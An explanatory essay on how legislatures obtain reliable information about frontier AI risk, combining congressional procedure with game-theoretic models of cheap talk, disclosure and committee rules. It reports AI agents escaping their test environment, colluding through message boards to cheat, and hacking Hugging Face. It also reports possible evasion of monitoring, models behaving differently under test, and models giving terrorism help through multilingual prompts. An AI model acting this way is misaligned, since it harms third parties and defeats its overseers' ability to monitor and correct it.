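# How Legislatures Acquire Reliable Technical Information About Frontier AI Risk

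## What do lawmakers need to know about frontier AI risk, and who knows it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and, as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that such systems cause mass death, a lasting loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. The harm could come through misuse, such as a terrorist group getting a model's help with a weapon, or through what the systems do on their own. The 26 members of the US House of Representatives who founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026 warned of both in their press release, which mentioned "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new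 AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills proposed by members of Congress as of the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ on points that depend on technical questions. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. To choose among them, a member needs some idea of how dangerous current models are, whether outside testers could tell, and how soon more dangerous models will arrive. Few members could run the tests themselves, and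 many of the people who can are employed by the companies the law would regulate.

### How Congress takes in information

Congress does most of its learning in committees. Standing committees are permanent. Each chamber's rules name them and assign them subjects, and they can send bills to the full chamber. The House had 20 and the Senate 16 in the 2025–26 Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025). Membership lets senators "develop specialized knowledge" of a committee's subject, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*.

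A chamber creates a select committee by separate resolution for one purpose, often because a new issue crosses the jurisdictions of the standing committees. Most are temporary, but the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence works much like a standing committee. Some select committees can consider bills, while others can only study or investigate. Joint committees have members from both chambers. The four that exist today conduct studies or do housekeeping, such as overseeing government printing. Congress has occasionally given a joint committee more power, such as the 2011 Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, which could consider legislative proposals.

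At a hearing, a committee questions witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) lists four types: legislative hearings on the subject of a bill, oversight hearings on how agencies carry out the law, investigative hearings into suspected wrongdoing, and Senate confirmation hearings on the president's nominees. Witnesses at investigative hearings are more likely to testify under oath and under subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. The press and public may attend a hearing unless the committee closes it under its chamber's rules. The chair has wide freedom in running the hearing, and the committee doesn't have to base its bill on what the witnesses said.

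Briefings are less formal. Experts, officials or company staff talk to members, usually with no oath and no published record, and any member or company can arrange one. In June 2026 Anthropic gave a closed-door demonstration of its Mythos model to lawmakers including Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. According to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. The model did so, then found and repaired the same flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino told reporters. The demonstration was vivid evidence, but Anthropic had chosen the task.

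Classified briefings cover information that would damage national security if disclosed, most of it from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes the rules on who may hear it. Staff need a security clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and a House member may have no more than two cleared staff in the personal office. The same limit applies to senators, except that those on certain committees, such as Armed Services and Foreign Relations, may have a third. "Closed forum" here means any meeting, private or classified, in which lawmakers and invited experts talk without press or public.

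### Facts, judgements and forecasts

What lawmakers need to know about frontier AI comes in three kinds, and they call for different handling.

Checkable facts are test results and events that a competent outsider with access could confirm. The most important case of 2026 became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their testing environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late August, alongside a technical report. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, and Jackson and Ford (2026) summarize the findings in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.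 No lawmaker could have guessed the details. Around 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, had cooperated through a message board to cheat on the task OpenAI was testing them on, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May.

Companies have facts like these first because the models run on their machines and the logs stay there, so members of Congress had to ask for them. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters pressing the companies to explain how their agents had got out and hacked other companies, and called for hearings. But a company may not have all the facts. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that about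 two weeks after OpenAI published its account, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. Either OpenAI had not found those sites or it had not told the public about them, and in both cases a lawmaker who relied on the company alone would have missed them.

Government testers also hold some of the facts. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), in late 2026 the center had $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress began asking in August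 why the reports had stopped. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the center's staff were now supposed to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that findings could be altered or muted. Other parts of government can still produce checkable results. When government watchdogs prompted the four most-used AI platforms, every one drew up proposals for a terrorist attack in the United States. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings on AI in response, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

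A private judgement is an informed person's opinion, based partly on experience that outsiders lack. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports both statements. No laboratory test would confirm or refute what Hubinger believes, so lawmakers have to go by the speaker's word, record and motives. Some were unconvinced. One ranking member (a committee's most senior minority-party member) told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

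Employees are the richest source of such judgements about unreleased systems, and their views may differ from their employer's official position. Academics also have such judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the most prominent critics of the field's direction, can speak without a company's permission. But outside academics usually work from published research and released models, so they know less about what is coming next.

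Informed people disagree about forecasts even when they share the evidence. The SAFE AI Act rests on a forecast about the pace of AI progress. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues think that is far too long, given how fast AI is advancing. Someone who had seen the same test results but expected progress to slow would consider it an ordinary lead time for a new regulator.

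No one has the answer to a forecast the way OpenAI had its logs. Companies know their own plans and latest internal results, and independent evaluators may have compared several companies' models. A legislature can collect a range of forecasts and the reasons behind them. If it hears only from a panel of like-minded experts, they will mislead it about how much is uncertain, even if each of them is honest.

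Different kinds of claim also sometimes appear in the same sentence. Hubinger's post is good evidence of what Hubinger believes, but a claim about whether AI will kill everyone is a forecast, which may be wrong even if it is sincere.

### Public or private, lasting or one-off

The debate over whether closed forums or standing committees inform lawmakers better involves two separate choices. One is whether the press and public can follow the proceedings. The other is whether the body lasts, with the same members and staff returning to the subject, or meets for one occasion and disbands. Bodies with all four combinations of these features exist.

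| | Lasting | One-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Senate Commerce Committee, a standing committee | Senate Watergate committee of 1973–74, a temporary select committee |
| **Private** | House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Senator Bernie Sanders's AI briefing, planned for 16 September 2026 |

The Commerce Committee is a typical standing committee, with open hearings and authority over bills. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the committee was also the setting for bipartisan talks on an AI bill, which OpenAI supported and which Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups viewed with suspicion.

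The Watergate committee, which investigated the 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters and then dissolved, shows that a temporary body can uncover hard facts. While testifying, White House adviser John Dean raised the possibility that the Oval Office had a taping system. The committee's investigators followed up, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed that it did. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) cites the episode as an example of a discovery that might never have happened without an investigation already under way.

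The House intelligence committee has permanent members, staff and subcommittees and does much of its work in secret. The Sanders briefing was a one-hour event on Capitol Hill with no such structure. It was open to senators of both parties and featured Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Senate's closed AI forums of 2023 belong in the same category as the briefing, though they ran as a series.

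The table matters for interpreting evidence. If lawmakers learn more from a standing committee than from a closed forum, the reason could be the committee's openness or its permanence, and comparing the committee with the forum cannot show which. A single case can also fit more than one box. In the first week of December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, faced open hearings in both chambers about whether the company's chips had reached China, and a House Intelligence briefing was due the week after. Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed select committee on AI could fit any of the four boxes, depending on how the Senate set it up.

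The Congressional Research Service notes that individual lawmakers cannot issue subpoenas or hold official hearings. So even if the new AI caucus lasts for years, it may still depend on the goodwill of the developers, experts and officials it hopes to hear from.

### Five tests

We can compare these formats by asking five questions about each. A format can do well on one question and badly on another, because a setting that encourages people to speak freely may also exclude those who would catch a mistake.

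1. Does the format get informed people into the room? A committee can usually compel a reluctant witness to come. Sanders could only invite, and the list of speakers for the September briefing had nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

2. Does it make them candid? People guard what they say when it can cost them something, and that goes for legislators too. The ranking member who dismissed Coxon's warning would talk about AI only on condition of anonymity.

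3. Does it expose their claims to checking? At an open Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said of Anthropic's Mythos model that "this tool broke into almost all of our classified systems", in hours rather than weeks, and gave the head of the National Security Agency as the source. An official then gave the Associated Press a narrower version: in a testing exercise the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, set the two side by side. The NSA declined to comment, so the public still cannot settle the matter, but the correction came only because Warner had repeated the claim in public. Had it stayed in a closed room, those present could have gone on believing it.

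4. Does it build knowledge that lasts? A one-hour briefing leaves behind whatever the senators remember. A committee keeps professional staff who can carry a subject from one year to the next, and other members can lean on them. The anonymous ranking member wanted an AI select committee for just this reason, telling Solender that it could "do that work for me".

5. Does it reach the members who vote? Every member votes on a bill that comes to the floor, and most will have sat on no committee that studied it. A House committee complained in 1974 that committees seldom shared findings with one another in time, and the Congressional Research Service still quotes the complaint. Secrecy makes this harder. The House intelligence committee can refuse a colleague entry to a closed session, or let the colleague in and forbid notes. In some cases the executive branch may tell only eight congressional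 leaders about a covert operation, which leaves more than 500 members to vote on related matters without knowing of it.

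## Why would an expert with a stake tell lawmakers the truth?

The people best placed to tell lawmakers how dangerous a frontier model is usually work for the company that built it. Suppose the company wants a milder law than lawmakers would choose if they knew the facts, and nobody can check its word. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of situation as an informed sender advising an uninformed receiver through cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the sender and that the receiver cannot check. It shows that the receiver can still learn something true, but only in coarse terms, and learns less the further apart the two sides' preferences are.

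### How much cheap talk can convey

Suppose the severity of the risk is a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as it could be), with every value equally likely, and the strictness of the law is measured on the same scale. The legislature wants strictness to match severity, and its loss is the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.2 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1. The company knows the severity exactly and wants a law 0.1 milder than the legislature does, a difference called its bias.

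With no advice, the legislature's best choice is the average, 0.5. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, and advice is useful only if it reduces that loss.

The company cannot credibly report the exact number. If lawmakers believed the number, a company that saw 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the law it wanted. Lawmakers would expect this and add 0.1 back, the company would then understate by 0.2, and so on. Whatever correction lawmakers make, the company gains by understating a little more, so lawmakers cannot work out the exact number from its report.

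Vaguer words work better because they rule out small lies. Suppose the company says only "high" or "low", and lawmakers take "low" to mean below some split point *s*. After "low" they pick the middle of the lower range, *s*/2. After "high" they pick the middle of the upper range, (1 + *s*)/2. The company will use the words truthfully only if, when severity is exactly *s*, it doesn't care which of the two laws it gets. Otherwise it would misreport values close to the split. At that point it wants a law of *s* − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two laws on offer:

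*s* − 0.1 = ½ × [*s*/2 + (1 + *s*)/2] = ¼ + *s*/2

The solution is *s* = 0.7, which puts the two laws at 0.35 and 0.85. At a severity of 0.7 the company wants 0.6, which is 0.25 from each law. Below 0.7 it prefers the milder law and says "low", and above 0.7 it prefers the stricter one and says "high". An even split at 0.5 would fail because the laws would be 0.25 and 0.75. A company that saw 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it would say "low" when the truth was "high".

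When severity falls in a range of length *L*, the average squared error is *L*²/12. This happens with probability *L*, so the loss is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031, a little over a third of the loss without advice. For any other bias *b*, the split is at 0.5 + 2*b*, by the same equation.

| Company's bias | Says "high" above | Law after "low" | Law after "high" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
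| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | never | 0.5 | none | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the split reaches 1 and the "high" range disappears. Even a company that knew the risk was as bad as possible would then want a law of only 0.75. That is halfway between the strictest law, at 1, and the 0.5 it gets when lawmakers hear nothing useful, so the company would gain nothing by reporting a high risk. A smaller bias allows more distinct messages. By the general formula in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017), a third message becomes possible once the bias drops below 1/12, and at a bias of 0.05 the loss falls to 0.016.

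The limit also hurts the company, whose average loss with the two-word code is 0.041. If it could commit to telling the exact truth, lawmakers would always match the law to the severity. The law would then be 0.1 from what the company wants, and the company's loss would be only 0.01. A company with a modest bias should therefore want a way to make itself unable to lie.

These figures describe the best that talk can do. In another equilibrium lawmakers ignore everything the company says, so the company has no reason to say anything meaningful, so lawmakers are right to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the most informative equilibrium if asked before the company learned the severity. But nothing guarantees that they reach it, and a committee convinced that every lobbyist lies could stay stuck. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum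 to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that the coarse equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

### Reassurance and alarm

Lawmakers learn much more from an alarm than from reassurance. At a bias of 0.2, an alarm places severity in the top tenth of the scale, so lawmakers who act on it are never off by more than 0.05. Reassurance rules out only that top tenth. It moves the law from 0.5 to 0.45, and the true severity may still be as high as 0.9. The company will also give reassurance nine times out of ten. So when a company with a stake in mild rules calls its models safe, lawmakers learn little, even if the company is following the code honestly. If the same company says the danger is grave, they should take it very seriously.

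When a sender wants stricter rules, a warning is less informative than a reassurance would be. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards and describing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Senators would learn more if these groups said that some feared risk was small. The letter also said that lawmakers lack "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Senators can judge that claim without trusting the groups, because they know how much they have been able to find out.

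All this assumes that lawmakers know who the sender is and whether the sender wants stricter or looser law. An employee may want much stricter law than the employer does, in which case the employee's warning is weaker evidence of risk than the same warning from the employer would be. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) described senators acting on warnings from staff while another developer, OpenAI, said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Two months later, senior Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier companies, as Mills (2026) recounted in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Warnings that staff give to colleagues are less likely to be attempts to shape the law, because they aren't addressed to Congress. It is harder to tell whether the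 companies themselves want stricter or looser law, and the evidence on that comes from their lobbying.

An alarm need not be perfectly reliable to be useful. The main finding of *Noisy talk*, a later paper on the same model, is that a small chance of garbled messages can leave both sides better off at almost every level of bias. The two-word example helps explain why. If lawmakers know that a few alarms are mistakes, they respond to each one a little less drastically. The company then has less to fear from raising an alarm, so it does so at lower levels of severity.

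People in laboratory experiments are more honest than the model predicts. Battaglini and colleagues had students in Hong Kong play the game with one sender and one receiver, on a scale of 0 to 100, with biases of 10 and 20, the same as in the example here. Senders conveyed more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, a common finding in experiments of this kind according to the paper, and receivers tended to follow the advice. But the students played for about $16 and had no lawyers or shareholders, so experts with a stake in legislation may not be as honest. Receivers also make mistakes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews research in which they sometimes trusted biased messages too much and sometimes discounted them too heavily.

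### Evidence a company can hide but not fake

A test result that others can reproduce is verifiable information, which a company can withhold but not alter. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have mostly studied either this case or cheap talk, although many real statements fall between the two, because lying is possible but has some downside for the speaker.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how strong verifiable evidence can be. If a company wants the mildest law it can get, whatever the truth, its unverifiable claims are worthless to lawmakers. But suppose they know it has a test score for severity, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst. If they treated silence as an average score of 0.5, every company scoring below 0.5 would publish to get a milder law. The silent companies would then average 0.75, so lawmakers would raise their guess,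 and companies scoring between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too. This continues until lawmakers treat silence as a score of 1 and every company with a better score has published. No law has to require disclosure, as long as lawmakers are suspicious enough. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives everyday cases where a buyer should be suspicious, such as when a furnace salesman has a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime.

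Most people are not suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play the game over 45 rounds. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. Senders revealed about 95% of 4s and 5s but hid most 2s, and they earned more by hiding a 2 because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Play reached the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted only when players took turns in both roles and everyone learned the true number after every round, which is feedback lawmakers rarely get.

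Even perfectly suspicious lawmakers would have trouble if they did not know whether the evidence existed. This explanation goes back to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which examines why company managers hold back information that would do the business no harm. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the company has a test score. A silent company may then have no score or may be hiding one. Lawmakers who hear nothing should set the law at 2/3, and companies with scores above 2/3 will stay silent. Half the silent companies are hiding scores that average 0.83, and the other half have no score and average 0.5. The overall average is 2/3, so a company hiding a score of 0.95 gets the same law as one that never ran the test.

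Even if lawmakers are 99% sure that a score exists, companies can still hide about the worst 9% of scores, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Unpublished safety tests

Sometimes outsiders do know that the evidence exists. In April 2025 Google told a reporter that it had tested its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week after Google first said so, it had still not published one, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, lawmakers should have assumed the worst until the report appeared, but that would have been harsh because companies also publish late for ordinary reasons. Google later published the report, but Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) shows that the delay was still drawing criticism in August. Google replied that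 it stood by its testing and reporting.

More often lawmakers are in the position Dye described. In the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight letter to OpenAI*, sent after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, lawmakers asked whether the models had disabled or evaded monitoring during the attack "or in any prior test". Lawmakers who have to ask about any prior test do not know which tests took place, so they can infer little from a company's silence about them. They also asked about reports that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a system it did not monitor by default. If the reports were true, OpenAI may have little to disclose about some tests, and lawmakers could not tell an honest "we have no record" from a dishonest one. They face the same problem with the undisclosed message sites that outside researchers later found.

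Government can withhold evidence too. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise, based on a US government framework for AI risks, in which testers found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards. For example, they asked Meta's Llama model in languages such as Marathi and Telugu how to join terrorist groups, and it explained. The government never released the finished report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Until WIRED's story appeared, a lawmaker who didn't know about the exercise would have had no reason to ask for the report.

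A company also chooses which tests to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who pick a test in private and can always claim that it gave no result. Such sellers tend towards simple pass/fail tests and set the pass mark too low. Buyers would learn more if a regulator set a higher one. AI companies could also set lenient tests under their safety frameworks, which sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). When a company both sets the threshold and does the grading, a result below the threshold may mainly reflect where the company set it.

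A developer could also announce one test, run others in private and publish only the flattering results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that this possibility can also hurt the sender, in this case the developer. If the audience is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender could have run, and the sender could gain from picking among them, the sender does worse than if it could promise to run only the announced test. The suspicion that others could be cherry-picking therefore hurts an honest developer, which gives it a reason of its own to support disclosure rules.

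Finally, a company can choose not to investigate a risk. Jin and colleagues cite older work in which sellers avoid testing a product so that nobody can later demand the results. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) models an expert who must spend resources to learn. The expert shares everything they learn but may choose to learn less. A company could therefore tell lawmakers everything it knows and still leave them poorly informed.

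### Where the models fit AI badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows the truth exactly, but AI developers do not, as OpenAI's slowness to notice its agents' conspiracy shows. Test results can also mislead developers, because a capable model may behave differently when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that researchers should use game theory to judge how far such tests support claims of safety. A developer whose model behaves well only in tests might sincerely report a reassuring result to lawmakers, and examining the developer's motives would not expose the mistake.

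An expert can be more honest when it knows less. Suppose the company knows only whether severity is above or below 0.5. If it says "above," the legislature sets the law at 0.75, and if it says "below," at 0.25. With a bias of 0.2 toward a weaker law, a company that knows the answer is "above" wants a law of about 0.55. That is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it tells the truth. The legislature's loss is 0.021, about a third of the 0.061 it suffers when the company knows the exact severity, because a company that knows less has fewer ways to mislead. But this holds only if what the company does know is correct and lawmakers know how much it knows. Lawmakers can't safely assume either about frontier AI, because developers keep discovering how their systems behave after building them.

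Reputation might solve part of this problem. A company that must return to the same committee year after year has a reason not to get caught lying, and a record of being right can make later claims credible. But claims about catastrophe seldom produce such a record. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If ten years pass without one, a lawmaker who had trusted them equally should now favor the optimist by only 53 to 47. If the catastrophe does happen, learning who was right comes too late to prevent it. Lawmakers can check smaller claims, such as whether a model can find flaws in a bank's software, and keep track of who was right. But someone planning one important deception has good reason to be accurate about small things until then.

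Squared error also treats a law that is too strict by 0.2 as being as bad as one that is too mild by 0.2. For catastrophic risk, many lawmakers would disagree. Suppose they consider an error toward mildness nine times as bad as an equal error toward strictness. With no advice they choose 0.75 instead of 0.5, and within any range they aim three quarters of the way up instead of at the middle. If the company, with its bias of 0.1, does not share their weighting, it sounds the alarm only above 0.95 instead of 0.7, and at a bias of 0.125 its advice conveys nothing. Lawmakers who fear disaster more than overregulation therefore learn less from such a company, because an alarm triggers a harsher response. If the company weighs the two errors as they do, it sounds the alarm above about 0.77, and most of the lost information is restored. So it matters a lot whether the people speaking for a company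 feel the public's losses as their own. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but its employees would be among the casualties of a real catastrophe, which may be one reason their warnings sound different from its statements.

The disclosure argument has another weakness, which isn't specific to AI: it works only if silence brings a stricter law. When members of Congress are unsure, they usually pass nothing, and existing law stays in place. A company that wants mild rules therefore loses little by keeping quiet, however suspicious lawmakers become. The executive branch may also lose little by staying silent. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, described Democrats still pushing for answers in October 2026 about a framework that everyone knew existed but the administration had not released.

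## Why give the subject to a standing committee?

Lawmakers who can't take a company's word about its own models can ask some of their colleagues to study the subject and advise the rest, as standing committees do in Congress. The best-known theory of why this might work is in Gilligan and Krehbiel's *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987). They argue that a committee will take the trouble to become expert only if it expects to influence the law, and that the full chamber can give it that influence by limiting its own power to amend the committee's bills.

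A chamber can consider a committee's bill under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, so members must choose between the bill and the law as it stands. An open rule allows any amendment. The terms refer to amendments on the floor, not to whether the committee meets in public, so a bill written after public hearings can come to the floor under a closed rule, and a bill written in secret can come under an open one.

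### Why a chamber would tie its own hands

A closed rule needs a majority vote, so the members who vote for one give up some of their own influence. The House of Representatives has adopted closed rules since the late nineteenth century. From 1883 a simple majority could adopt a special order, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill, and some of these orders banned all amendments.

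Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that legislatures limit amendments to committee bills to encourage committees to develop expertise. Committee specialists know more than their colleagues and may use that knowledge to steer a bill towards what they want. Knowing this, their colleagues discount the committee's advice and, without limits on amendments, would rewrite its bills. The committee would then have little reason to spend months learning the subject, and the chamber would vote without understanding it.

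In their model, the chamber first commits to an open or a closed rule. The committee then decides whether to specialize, which means spending resources to learn the facts, for example by holding hearings, issuing subpoenas or assigning staff to the problem. The chamber sees whether the committee has specialized but not what it found. Finally, the committee proposes a bill and the chamber votes.

Replacing the company in the earlier example with a committee shows how the two rules differ. Severity again runs from 0 to 1, and the committee wants a law 0.1 milder than the chamber does. The current law is at 0.5, which a chamber with no information would also choose. Under an open rule, a committee that has studied the subject can convey no more than the company could, so the chamber's expected loss is again 0.031.

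Under a closed rule, the chamber gives up the power to amend the committee's bill, so the committee usually has nothing to gain by hiding what it knows. Suppose the committee finds that severity is 0.8 and proposes the law it likes best, 0.7. The chamber can work out from the bill that severity is 0.8 and would like to raise the law to match. But it can only accept 0.7 or keep the existing law of 0.5, so it accepts 0.7.

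The committee is no longer frank when the right law is close to the existing one or a little milder. If severity is between 0.4 and 0.6, the chamber keeps the existing law of 0.5. If it is between 0.2 and 0.4, the only bill the committee can pass is 0.1, which is much milder than the chamber wants. The chamber can't trust a smaller reduction, because a committee that saw a severity of 0.45 could claim it was 0.4 and get a law of 0.3, which it would prefer to 0.5. On average the law is 0.1 too mild, which adds 0.010 to the chamber's loss. The remaining errors add another 0.005, for a total of 0.015, half the loss under the open rule.

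The closed rule also makes the committee willing to work harder. A committee with a bias of 0.1 will put in up to 0.053 of effort, measured in the same units as the loss, to learn the severity under an open rule and up to 0.088 under a closed one. If the work takes 0.07, the committee will do it only under a closed rule, and the chamber's loss then falls from 0.083, its loss when it knows nothing about the severity, to 0.015.

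This bargain gets worse as the committee's views move away from the chamber's. At a bias of 0.2, the closed rule leaves the chamber with a loss of 0.083, practically the same as if it had no information, while an informed committee under an open rule would leave it with a loss of 0.061. Gilligan and Krehbiel therefore classify committees as moderate, extreme or very extreme. On this scale, the chamber should grant a closed rule to any committee with a bias below about 0.16 and refuse it to any with a bias above about 0.20. Between those values, it should grant one only if the committee would not otherwise study the subject.

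The model covers a single bill, so it leaves out one advantage of a standing committee. Members who expect to handle a subject for years can spread the effort of learning it over many bills. In principle, the chamber could break its promise and amend the committee's bill after receiving it, but the promise is easier to believe when it comes up repeatedly. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the House also makes the promise more credible by delegating procedural decisions to the Speaker, the Rules Committee and party leaders. The theory fits the Senate less well, because a simple majority there can't normally bar amendments.

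The weakest assumption in the case for a standing committee on frontier AI is that a committee that spends time and money studying the subject will learn the truth. It can hire staff and hold hearings and still depend on what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic choose to disclose.

### Two advisers who lean opposite ways

Committee members disagree with one another, and the chamber may learn more by hearing both sides. In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel extended the theory to a committee with two informed members. One wants a stricter law than the chamber does, and the other wants one that is milder by the same amount. Both know the severity, and each sends the chamber a recommendation without seeing the other's.

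Under an open rule, the chamber follows the two advisers if they agree and sets the law at 0.5 if they disagree. The prospect of a law at 0.5 keeps them honest when the true severity is far from the middle. Suppose each has a bias of 0.1, one toward a milder law and the other toward a stricter one, and severity is 0.9. The adviser who leans mild wants a law of 0.8. Contradicting the other adviser would produce a law of 0.5, which is much further from 0.8 than 0.9 is, so this adviser has no reason to do it. At a severity of 0.65, the same adviser wants 0.55 and would cause a disagreement to get 0.5. The chamber therefore learns the exact severity below 0.3 and above 0.7 and nothing in between. If each bias is 0.2, it learns nothing between 0.1 and 0.9.

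Battaglini and colleagues, who tested the theory in an experiment, calculate that the expected loss with two advisers is 0.0053 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.0427 at a bias of 0.2. With one adviser, the losses are 0.031 and 0.061. A second adviser therefore reduces the loss by a much larger proportion when both advisers' preferences are close to the chamber's.

Under a closed rule, one of the two members writes the bill and the other only comments on it. If the comment supports the bill, the chamber passes it, and if not, the existing law stays. The expected loss is 0.0073 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.0187 at a bias of 0.2. The closed rule is slightly worse than the open rule for the moderate pair, because the member who writes the bill can tilt it, but much better for the pair whose views are further apart. The two rules are equally good at a bias of 0.125. With a single committee the pattern was reversed,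 and the chamber did better under a closed rule when the committee's views were close to its own.

These figures depend on an assumption about what lawmakers do when their advisers disagree. Krishna and Morgan (2001) found in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* that the chamber can do better by choosing its reply to each possible disagreement so that the adviser who caused it ends up worse off. Neither adviser then gains by lying, so under an open rule the chamber learns the exact severity and has zero loss for any bias up to 0.25. Under a closed rule some loss always remains, such as 0.0013 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.0107 at 0.2.

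However, the replies that make this work are odd. Suppose that, with biases of 0.1, the adviser who leans strict reports 0.62 and the one who leans mild reports 0.58. The chamber can't tell who is lying, so its reply has to deter both, and only a law of at most 0.42 or at least 0.78 would do so. Lawmakers would have to hear two nearly identical recommendations and then choose a law far from either, because they had concluded that the truth lay there. In an early draft, the economist Marco Battaglini (1999) rejects such outcomes because they depend on contrived beliefs and fail if there is even a tiny chance that an adviser has made an honest mistake.

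*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows a more natural way for a chamber to get fully honest advice. Most laws settle more than one question, and the chamber can trust each adviser on only the question where that adviser has no reason to mislead. Suppose a bill must decide how strictly to test frontier models and how tightly to restrict AI chip exports. A model developer wants looser testing but agrees with the chamber on exports. A chipmaker wants looser export limits but agrees with the chamber on testing. If both know both subjects, the chamber should believe the chipmaker about testing and the developer about exports.

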